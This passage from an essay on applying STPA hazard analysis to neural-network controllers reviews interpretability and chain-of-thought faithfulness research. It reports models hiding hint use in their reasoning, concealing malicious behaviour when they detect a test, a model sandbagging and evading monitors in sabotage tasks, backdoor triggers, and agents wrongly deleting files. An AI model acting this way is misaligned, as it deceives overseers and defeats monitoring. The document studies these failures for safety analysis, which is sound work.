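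When two routes leave the same square, the channels for their directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. Removing the connections responsible left both routes active. This suppression doesn't involve the channels for distant plans, so the network can store a second push across a square while still carrying out the first. Finally, the network copies the boxes' routes into channels for the player, extracts the next move at the player's square, and makes that move.

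Taufeeque and colleagues found no step in this process that calculates a route's length. The network chooses the route that connects first, which is usually a short one because each kernel extends a route by one square at a time. To test whether the network was choosing the shortest route or the first to connect, they started it with a 13-square route and a 7-square route already drawn, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

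A behavioural tester would probably have recorded the rule as "prefers the shorter route", which the penalty of 0.1 per move also encourages. On ordinary levels, that rule and the real one nearly always lead to the same moves, just as going for the coin and going to the end of the level do in CoinRun. Here, understanding the mechanism helped identify the unusual situation in which the two rules would lead to different moves.

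Studying the weights also changed an earlier conclusion. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not generate and compare several plans. In the later account, the network does compare routes, but through competition at individual squares. This may be why a probe for the value of a whole plan found nothing.

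### How complete the Sokoban account is

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels on 10,000 moves by editing the channels to make the network choose a different move.

| Activity edited | Edits that changed the move |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box routes | 86.3% |
| Player routes | 53.2% |
| Box routes, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
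| Player routes, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The top two rows are unsurprising because those channels come just before the output. For box routes, reading the channels directly was simpler than using the old probe but not clearly more accurate, because the two margins of error overlap. The player's routes matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

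In another test, they erased the network's memory of earlier moves in selected channels. Erasing it in the 59 channels they had identified as holding routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. Erasing it in a random 37 of the route channels reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

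None of these figures measures how much of the network's behaviour the account would predict by itself. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain when the network leaves one box to work on another, or why moving the player one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. In a vehicle, such an unexplained change of plan could be the unsafe action the analyst was trying to explain.

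The work was still laborious. It built on several years of research into the same design, and the researchers inspected every channel by hand. They also had to work out how far the picture in each channel was shifted relative to the board, which was up to two squares. They checked four more networks trained from different random starting points, using a simple automatic method to label the channels, and found similar kernels. The labelling therefore won't have to be repeated from scratch for each newly trained network of this design, although the automatic method only partly reproduced the original labels.

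Sokoban was also well suited to this kind of analysis. The network sees the whole board, has four possible moves, and keeps its state in grids that match the board. A drone controller has noisy sensors and continuous commands, and investigators have nothing as convenient as a board to compare its network's activity with. Taufeeque and colleagues say that other designs and tasks might produce quite different algorithms. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether the finding extends to networks and environments in general.

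In STPA terms, the channels that mark boxes and targets clearly belong to the process model. The extension kernels are harder to place because they fit two categories. They encode where a push will send a box, which makes them part of the process model under the *STPA Handbook*'s treatment of a PID controller's constants. They also carry out the search, which makes them part of the control algorithm. The analyst can still separate failures by their effects. A plan that goes through a wall results from an error in the process model of the board, while choosing a 13-square route over a 7-square one results from the control algorithm.

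### Attribution graphs for language models

A language model has no board or list of possible moves, and most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think the neurons do this because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A popular response is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Training balances two aims:

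loss = reconstruction error + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but usually less accurate. The researcher then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative of this technique to trace connections between features. These features reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers, so a "replacement model" can use them in place of those layers. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the next token (a word or part of a word), and draw the result as an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they remove the weak ones, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. They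 then group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To check this path in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

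Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model sometimes planned its rhymes. When it had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it started the new line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the necessary features.

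### What the replacement model leaves out

These examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One difficulty is that the replacement model is not very accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer language model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. To study a single prompt, they add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which makes the output match exactly. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

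In some graphs, the error nodes hide nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. An analyst would particularly want to understand a refusal like this, because it shows a safety rule working in unusual conditions.

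The original graphs also leave out how attention determines which earlier words a language model draws information from, and treat that selection as fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that happened through attention.

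Researchers have been working on this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs four months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) introduced another way to trace why the model attends where it does, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Both methods make the graphs more informative, but the circuits are still specific to particular prompts, as the later paper's title suggests.

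The features have faults that also affect sparse autoencoders. In feature splitting, a concept breaks up into many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no single feature active for all of them. Their larger sets of features were more fragmented than the smaller ones. In a related fault called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, so a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles.

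These faults could mislead a hazard analyst. She might find a feature for "instruction from the user not to delete files" that is active whenever the agent obeys. If the agent then deletes a file while the feature is inactive, the model may have failed to represent the instruction, or it may have represented it with a different feature, and the two cases would call for different remedies.

Labels are unreliable too. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels on addition, where they could try every combination of inputs. They had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse in less clear-cut subjects, such as shades of refusal.

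### Words that a model is disposed to say

A newer method needs no separate dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read the model's activity in terms of words that the model might produce later. They ask how a small change in the activity *h* at layer *ℓ* would affect the final layer, and average the answer over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

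*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

The method multiplies the current activity by *J*_ℓ and passes the result through the model's normal output stage, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activity would tend to make the model output, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

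The lens often picks out words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers along the way. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or had identified search results as an attempt to hijack its instructions.

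Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that these representations work as a shared workspace. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the workspace, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

If this is right, the lens is best suited to the part of the process model that holds the facts the network is reasoning with about a situation. An analyst would learn less from it about routine responses, much as people can report little about a practised skill. The lens also covers only single-token concepts unless the researcher uses an extension, and its readings are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers.

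The lens could help with models that recognise a test. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace during some safety evaluations, even when the model had not written them. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had previously concealed. A tester who can't imitate real service convincingly may therefore be able to disable the row "this looks like a test" inside the model. The resulting behaviour is worth investigating, but it doesn't measure what the model would do in service, because removing part of the workspace may also damage the model's judgement.

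### When several circuits fit

The path that researchers trace from input to action may be only one of several explanations that fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic interpretability is "identifiable", meaning whether only one explanation fits the evidence.

Redundancy is one reason it might not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes some connections in language models as OR gates, which typically join backup paths for the same function. Suppose the brake network in the earlier hydroplaning example had learned to brake in response to either weight on the wheels or wheel spin. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that explains its braking on dry runways could report either path. A researcher who removed one path at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither mattered.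 If the wheels hydroplaned, a researcher who had reported only the wheel-spin path would predict no braking, but the network would brake.

The choice of units adds further ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues point out that their lens has more word directions than the model's activity has dimensions, so the same activity can be written as many different mixtures of words. They handle this by preferring mixtures of few words, which is reasonable but is still the researcher's choice.

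Defenders of the method reasonably reply that these explanations are still far more constrained than behavioural ones, because a proposed circuit has to fit the network's weights and the results of interventions as well as its actions. Researchers can also remove two paths together, which would expose the redundancy in the braking example. A hazard analyst also doesn't need a unique explanation. She can use any of the circuits that fit if they all predict the same action in a hazardous situation. If their predictions differ, she can test the network in that situation to rule some of them out.

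This works when someone has thought of both circuits. The number of possible combinations of parts doubles with each added part, so nobody can remove every combination in turn. The agreement between Taufeeque and colleagues' five Sokoban networks shows that training tends to produce the same structure, but another description of that structure might fit equally well.

### Explanations outside the cases that produced them

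STPA covers unusual combinations of conditions, where a simplified account of a network is most likely to be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement model could reproduce the original perfectly on its training data, yet work differently and make large errors on other inputs. They reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the replacement match every layer as well as the final output. They also test whether the graphs predict the effects of editing a feature. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

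An account based on the weights has an advantage here because the kernels that extend a Sokoban route are the same on every board, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues make this contrast, and the route-length experiment supports it, since the network behaved as the account implied even in a situation that would hardly ever arise in play. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read general connections between features from the weights. They had some success with adding small numbers but found most connections difficult to understand.

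Coverage is a separate problem because each graph explains only one token, and an agent might write 40 tokens to issue a single command and thousands in the course of a task. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually understand a graph in one or two hours when the method works, not counting the time to check their interpretation. They call their examples existence proofs and say they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

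For a command to delete a file, an analyst might need to explain only why the model chose "delete" and the file's name. She could start with the contexts named in her unsafe control actions, trace the model's choice in each, then change one condition at a time and check whether the same features were responsible. That would be a sensible use of a few days' work, but it would miss any context not on her list.

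Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem, this would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking the model safe, because they could easily have missed one. Finding a mechanism and confirming it by intervention is much stronger evidence, so the method is better at adding loss scenarios than at ruling them out.

### What the analyst can use

The Sokoban account comes closer to a specification that predicts actions in untested contexts than anything behavioural testing produced for a network of similar size. An analyst still can't trace it like Leveson's altitude switch, because part of the network is unexplained and small changes to the board can alter the plan unexpectedly. An attribution graph for a language model supports predictions about close variations of one prompt, and the analyst has to check even those by running the model.

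Interpretability is most useful for separating a wrong process model from a bad rule. Swapping Texas for California while leaving everything else alone is the comparison that STPA requires, and outside testing can't make it as directly. However, a failed edit is hard to interpret. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan at one square in the 2024 study, the rest of the network's activity still contained the old plan, and they suspected that this contradiction caused some of the failures. If an engineer overwrites "stopped" with "moving" and the brake command still doesn't appear, the rule may be at fault, or other parts of the network may still hold "stopped".

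A successful edit also needs a control like Bush and colleagues' random weights. Without one, the engineer can't rule out that the edit changed the network's behavior merely by disturbing it.

Knowing the mechanism can also suggest a remedy. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in its workspace. Removing these words from the workspace largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the training worked as they intended.

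The repair to the Sokoban network was more precise. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and it failed on some larger ones. To run it on these boards, the researchers had to replace its final stage with a small probe. They then saw that the activity marking a route faded as the route grew longer, so the plan never reached the target. They multiplied the weights that maintain the route by 1.2, and without retraining, the network solved a zigzag puzzle at sizes up to 25 by 25. It had failed above 15 by 15 before the change. But with a factor of 1.4, on one 40-by-40 board, the plan became stuck in a loop and the network could no longer back out of a dead end.

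## Self-report: asking the controller how it decides

An analyst can ask a language model why it took an action, just as an analyst can ask a pilot about braking late. The model also often writes out reasoning before it acts. Its own account is therefore another possible source of evidence for reconstructing the control algorithm, and it is easy to obtain.

Suppose an agent that is freeing disk space deletes a folder of customer records. Before the deletion, it may have written out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, such as "this folder looks like a cache, so I can remove it". Afterwards, the analyst can ask the agent why it deleted the folder, or ask more generally how it decides which folders are safe to delete. Of these three reports, only the chain of thought comes before the deletion and could have helped cause it. The later explanation is a new output of the network, and the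 general answer may have no connection with any particular decision.

A controller with no language output cannot provide self-reports. The Sokoban network and the delivery drone's network produce only commands. Engineers could attach a language model to comment on the commands, but its comments would be guesses about the controller.

### Hints that change the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured it by giving a model the same multiple-choice question without and then with a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

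*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the rates they found as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Further training that rewarded correct results raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting the hints came to rely on them more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying result for a hazard analyst, because the training had in effect taught the models the rule "use the leaked answer", and their reasoning text almost never stated it.

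Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested, and its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his criterion for an acknowledgment was broader.

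The rate also depends on the scoring method. A second way of scoring the same texts raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. An analyst therefore can't apply a percentage from one of these studies to her own controller. The differences between hints may be a better guide. Models acknowledged a hint that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%.

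Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although there is little reason to discuss hints in the answer when the task is to select one option. In either case, the analyst needs the reasoning itself, which some suppliers withhold or summarise.

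Some researchers think these experiments judge models too harshly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Similarly, a pilot who says he braked hard because the runway was short can be telling the truth even though he leaves out most of what influenced him. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found relatively low rates of unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

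### When a task requires written reasoning

A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. It can take in "the professor says A" in one pass without needing to write anything about the professor. A calculation with many steps may not fit into one pass, and then the model has to write down intermediate results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, builds on this difference in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad for difficult work, and asks whether the scratchpad contains enough to detect behaviour of interest.

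METR gave the models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were trivial, while others needed working out. One was a software change note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. But the models didn't reliably meet the stricter standard of saying that they were using a clue, even when the clue was complex.

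METR then gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. With a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine if one run in 1,000 used a clue. METR also told the detector what to look for, which an analyst investigating an unexplained action may not be able to do. And METR had to write an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently.

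Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argued that earlier failures came from tasks a model could do without writing out its reasoning, where the written reasoning may only justify an answer the model has already reached. Dhoot repeated their experiment in 2026 on 11 models from six families. The rate at which the models followed simple hints without disclosing them was well above the baseline, but they followed hints that required computation hardly more often than chance would explain.

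Necessity is not a complete safeguard, however. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models patient records and asked for a diagnosis from a list of ten thyroid conditions. They removed one item from a record, such as the patient's sex, and compared the share of correct diagnoses with the item (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). From these they calculated

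*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

which is the smallest share of the correct diagnoses that the item must have influenced. If a model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, to use invented numbers, the item influenced at least 20% of the correct diagnoses. Reasoning that reported its influences should cite the item at least that often.

Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing out its reasoning first. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a record entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. In its written reasoning, the model almost never cited either one as grounds for the diagnosis.

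They also checked whether the model could have applied these items after writing its reasoning. They took reasoning produced without the item, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the item there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, which the items changed without being mentioned in it.

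As in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, the influence shows up only across many choices, and the comparison doesn't identify which individual choices it affected. Bürger and colleagues tested models of up to 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks, so larger models may differ. The researchers expect reasoning to become a reliable guide when a model must spend many consecutive steps on a factor. If so, an agent working out an elaborate way around an access restriction would probably leave a trace in its reasoning. An agent that leans slightly towards deleting a folder because its name sounds temporary might leave no trace, and that slight lean is enough to cause an unsafe control action.

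### A less monitorable model

Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model, since a model that can do more computation between words needs to write less. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading its chain of thought is less able to predict aspects of its behaviour. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

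According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The overview adds that these findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

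Even with these qualifications, the trend is bad for this use of the chain of thought. An analyst who has shown that one version's reasoning is informative would have to repeat the work when the supplier replaces that version. Fortune (2026) reports concern about Astra's looped Transformer design, which runs the same layers repeatedly. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. That would remove the reason to expect complex reasoning to appear in text.

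### Explanations given afterwards

A model's explanation of something it has already done can be wrong even when the question is simple and the model has no incentive to mislead. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined these results to get 95.

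When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and descriptions of it are common in the text models learn from. The model may just have given a plausible explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did.

Both methods give 95, so the false explanation does no harm here, but it could mislead someone trying to predict errors. They would look for forgotten carries, which can occur only in sums that involve a carry. The method in the graph could also be wrong by ten whenever its rough estimate was poor, even in a sum with no carry, such as 52 plus 43.

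This is one example from one model, so it doesn't establish how often later explanations are wrong. The model also answered without writing out any working. If it had written out the addition first, those steps could have been part of the calculation, as METR's results suggest they are when a model needs them. An analyst who can choose should therefore collect the reasoning written before an action rather than rely on questions afterwards.

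### Asking a model for the weights behind its choices

An experimenter can check a model's answers about its general decision rules if she already knows those rules. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices by known rules. The design is a version of policy capturing, which psychologists use to study how doctors and stockbrokers make decisions.

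The training data came from 100 invented decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of decision. "Macbeth", for example, chose between two condominiums that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and the decision-maker preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The data included 50 choices per decision-maker, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

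After training, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make 5,000 new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated closely with the intended ones (.84 and .87). In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They then trained the models on correct answers for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half.

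| Correlation between stated and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before training in self-report | .54 | .50 |
| Trained preferences, after training in self-report | .74 | .75 |
| The models' existing preferences, before | .46 | .40 |
| The models' existing preferences, after | .71 | .70 |

Common sense can't explain the results in the first two rows, because the preference weights were random. A model can't infer that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, for example. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, gave weights that were almost unrelated to them, with correlations of .10 and −.01.

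The last two rows show that the skill transferred to preferences the models already had. In this test, the models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. This result is more useful in practice, because nobody plants an ordinary controller's preferences. It is also less certain, because a model's existing preferences presumably resemble common sense, so an outsider might have guessed many of them. The training could also have improved the answers partly by teaching the models how to use the scale.

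Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest comparable correlation found in people is about .80. The trained models did well by that standard, but their correlation of .74 means the stated weights account for only about 55% of the variation in the estimated weights. Some of the remaining variation may be error in the estimates, which came from a limited number of choices.

A hazard analyst also needs to know more than average weights. Suppose an agent correctly reports that, when deciding what to delete, it gives great weight to a file's age and little to its owner. The analyst can infer that old files are at risk, but not what happens when the modification date is missing or whether some folder name overrides everything else. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with several attributes, and leave open whether the training would help with other kinds of decision.

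### Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models examined their own workings. Training a model to make certain choices may also have disposed it to describe those choices correctly without such an examination. The same uncertainty applies to the study they built on, *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices that didn't describe the tendency, and the models then described it with significant accuracy.

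They also trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't output the trigger. An analyst writing an unsafe control action would then know the behaviour but not the context in which it occurs.

One test for self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers, and each did so better than other models could. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by silently working out its answer and reporting some feature of it, without knowing how it reached that answer.

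Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 models questions about grammar and word prediction, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues had trained their models for the task.

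In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested models' self-knowledge by inserting the pattern for a concept into their internal activity and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings, and rarely reported one when he had inserted nothing. Because Lindsey knew what he had inserted, a correct answer is good evidence that the report depended on the model's internal state. But with a detection rate this low, an answer of "I notice nothing" gives the analyst very little information.

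An analyst can use an accurate report whether or not it came from introspection, but the source matters when she can't check the report. An explanation based on common sense will tend to be right about ordinary behaviour and wrong when the network has learned something peculiar, which is when she most needs an accurate explanation.

### Cars that state their reasons

Self-report is most relevant to physical control in vision-language-action models, which take camera images, write out reasoning, and output a path for a vehicle or movements for a robot. Developers often present the written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems treated the chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

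Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposed that reasoning in driving models is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the planned path. They trained models with different information removed and found that planning could remain strong without the reasoning. This shows that a model can learn to drive without writing out its reasoning, but it leaves open whether a model that does write out its reasoning follows it.

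Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that by editing the text of the model's reasoning. They kept the camera images fixed and measured how far the planned path moved. One type of edit might change "nudge left" to "nudge right". Since any change of wording can disturb the output, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

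The table gives the average movement of the path as a percentage of the camera effect, calculated from their results. AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two sets of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated by template | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 19% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
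| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. ORION's planner receives a summary signal from the language model rather than the written words, which an engineer can see from the architecture. Manalu and colleagues left out another model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't use the reasoning output at all. In STPA terms, the control structure for such a model has no arrow from the text to the path, so the text can't be part of the control algorithm.

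Of the four models, only Alpamayo-1.5 changed its path substantially in response to all three changes of content. Deleting its reasoning hardly moved the path, so the model apparently doesn't need the text but can still be misdirected by it. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, but that is relative to blanking the cameras, which is an extreme standard. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did. If much of that is sideways, the shift is more than half the width of a typical lane.

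They also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. In scenes where the reasoning specified a left or right movement, AutoVLA ended up on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The measurement may explain part of that failure. Alpamayo's reasoning often describes small nudges within a lane, and on a left bend, a car that nudges right can still finish to the left of where it started.

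Even so, the comparison shows that accurate text isn't proof that the text controls the car, and that text with some control may still describe the action badly. AutoVLA's text predicts the path's direction well, although changing most of the text's content barely affects the path. Presumably the text and the path both follow from the camera images and the driving instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on the path, but the direction it states is a poor guide to the path's direction.

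In a further experiment on three of the models, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object that the reasoning had cited, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning consistently left out the object, which is evidence that the text follows what the cameras show. However, the new path didn't always match the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, while the path stayed roughly the same. An engineer who checked only the text would have concluded that the car had responded.

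A driving model's answers to questions about causes cannot replace these tests. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what in a scene affected the car and what would have happened if, for instance, a green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Across models, accuracy on the questions was not statistically related to the accuracy of the planned paths. When the prompt described a changed scene, most models either overreacted or kept the path they had planned for the original scene.

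Developers are trying to make the text and the path agree. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes training that enforces consistency between them around roadworks. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) describes training that requires the model to make a decision based on the scene before it sees candidate future paths, so that the known outcome can't shape the reasoning. Such training could make the text a better predictor of the path. To show that the training also made the text a cause of the path, developers would have to edit the text and measure the effect on the path, as Manalu and colleagues did.

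### Treating a report as a hypothesis

Self-report doesn't predict actions in untested contexts well enough to replace a specification. The best reports of general rules are approximate even for choices with five known attributes, and Betley and colleagues' models couldn't output the trigger that changed their behavior. If an agent reports that it never deletes files outside its folder, the analyst can test that claim, but she would have written the constraint without the report.

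Reports are more useful for separating a wrong process model from a bad control algorithm. If the agent writes "this folder looks like a cache" before deleting it, that suggests its process model was wrong. The analyst can change the sentence to "this folder holds customer records" and run the agent again from that point, with a paraphrase of the original sentence as a control. If the edit stops the deletion and the paraphrase doesn't, the stated belief probably mattered. If the agent deletes the folder despite the edit, the result is as hard to interpret as a failed edit to a network's activity, because the agent may still represent the folder internally as a cache.

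Engineers can also use a report to choose a remedy. If the agent mistakes live folders for caches, they can give it a tool that shows when a program last used a folder. They can also have a monitor read the chain of thought and hold back a deletion when the stated reason is a guess. Training the agent to write better reasons is riskier. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that direct training on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions.

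Self-report is therefore better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence. An analyst can ask an agent the same question in twenty different ways within minutes, and a wrong suggestion wastes only the time she spends testing it. She can add each reason the agent gives to the list of loss scenarios, alongside those from experts and from STPA's standard prompts. But she shouldn't remove a scenario because the agent denied it or didn't mention it, since models in these experiments regularly left out things that had changed their answers.

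## Experiments in which the right answer was planted

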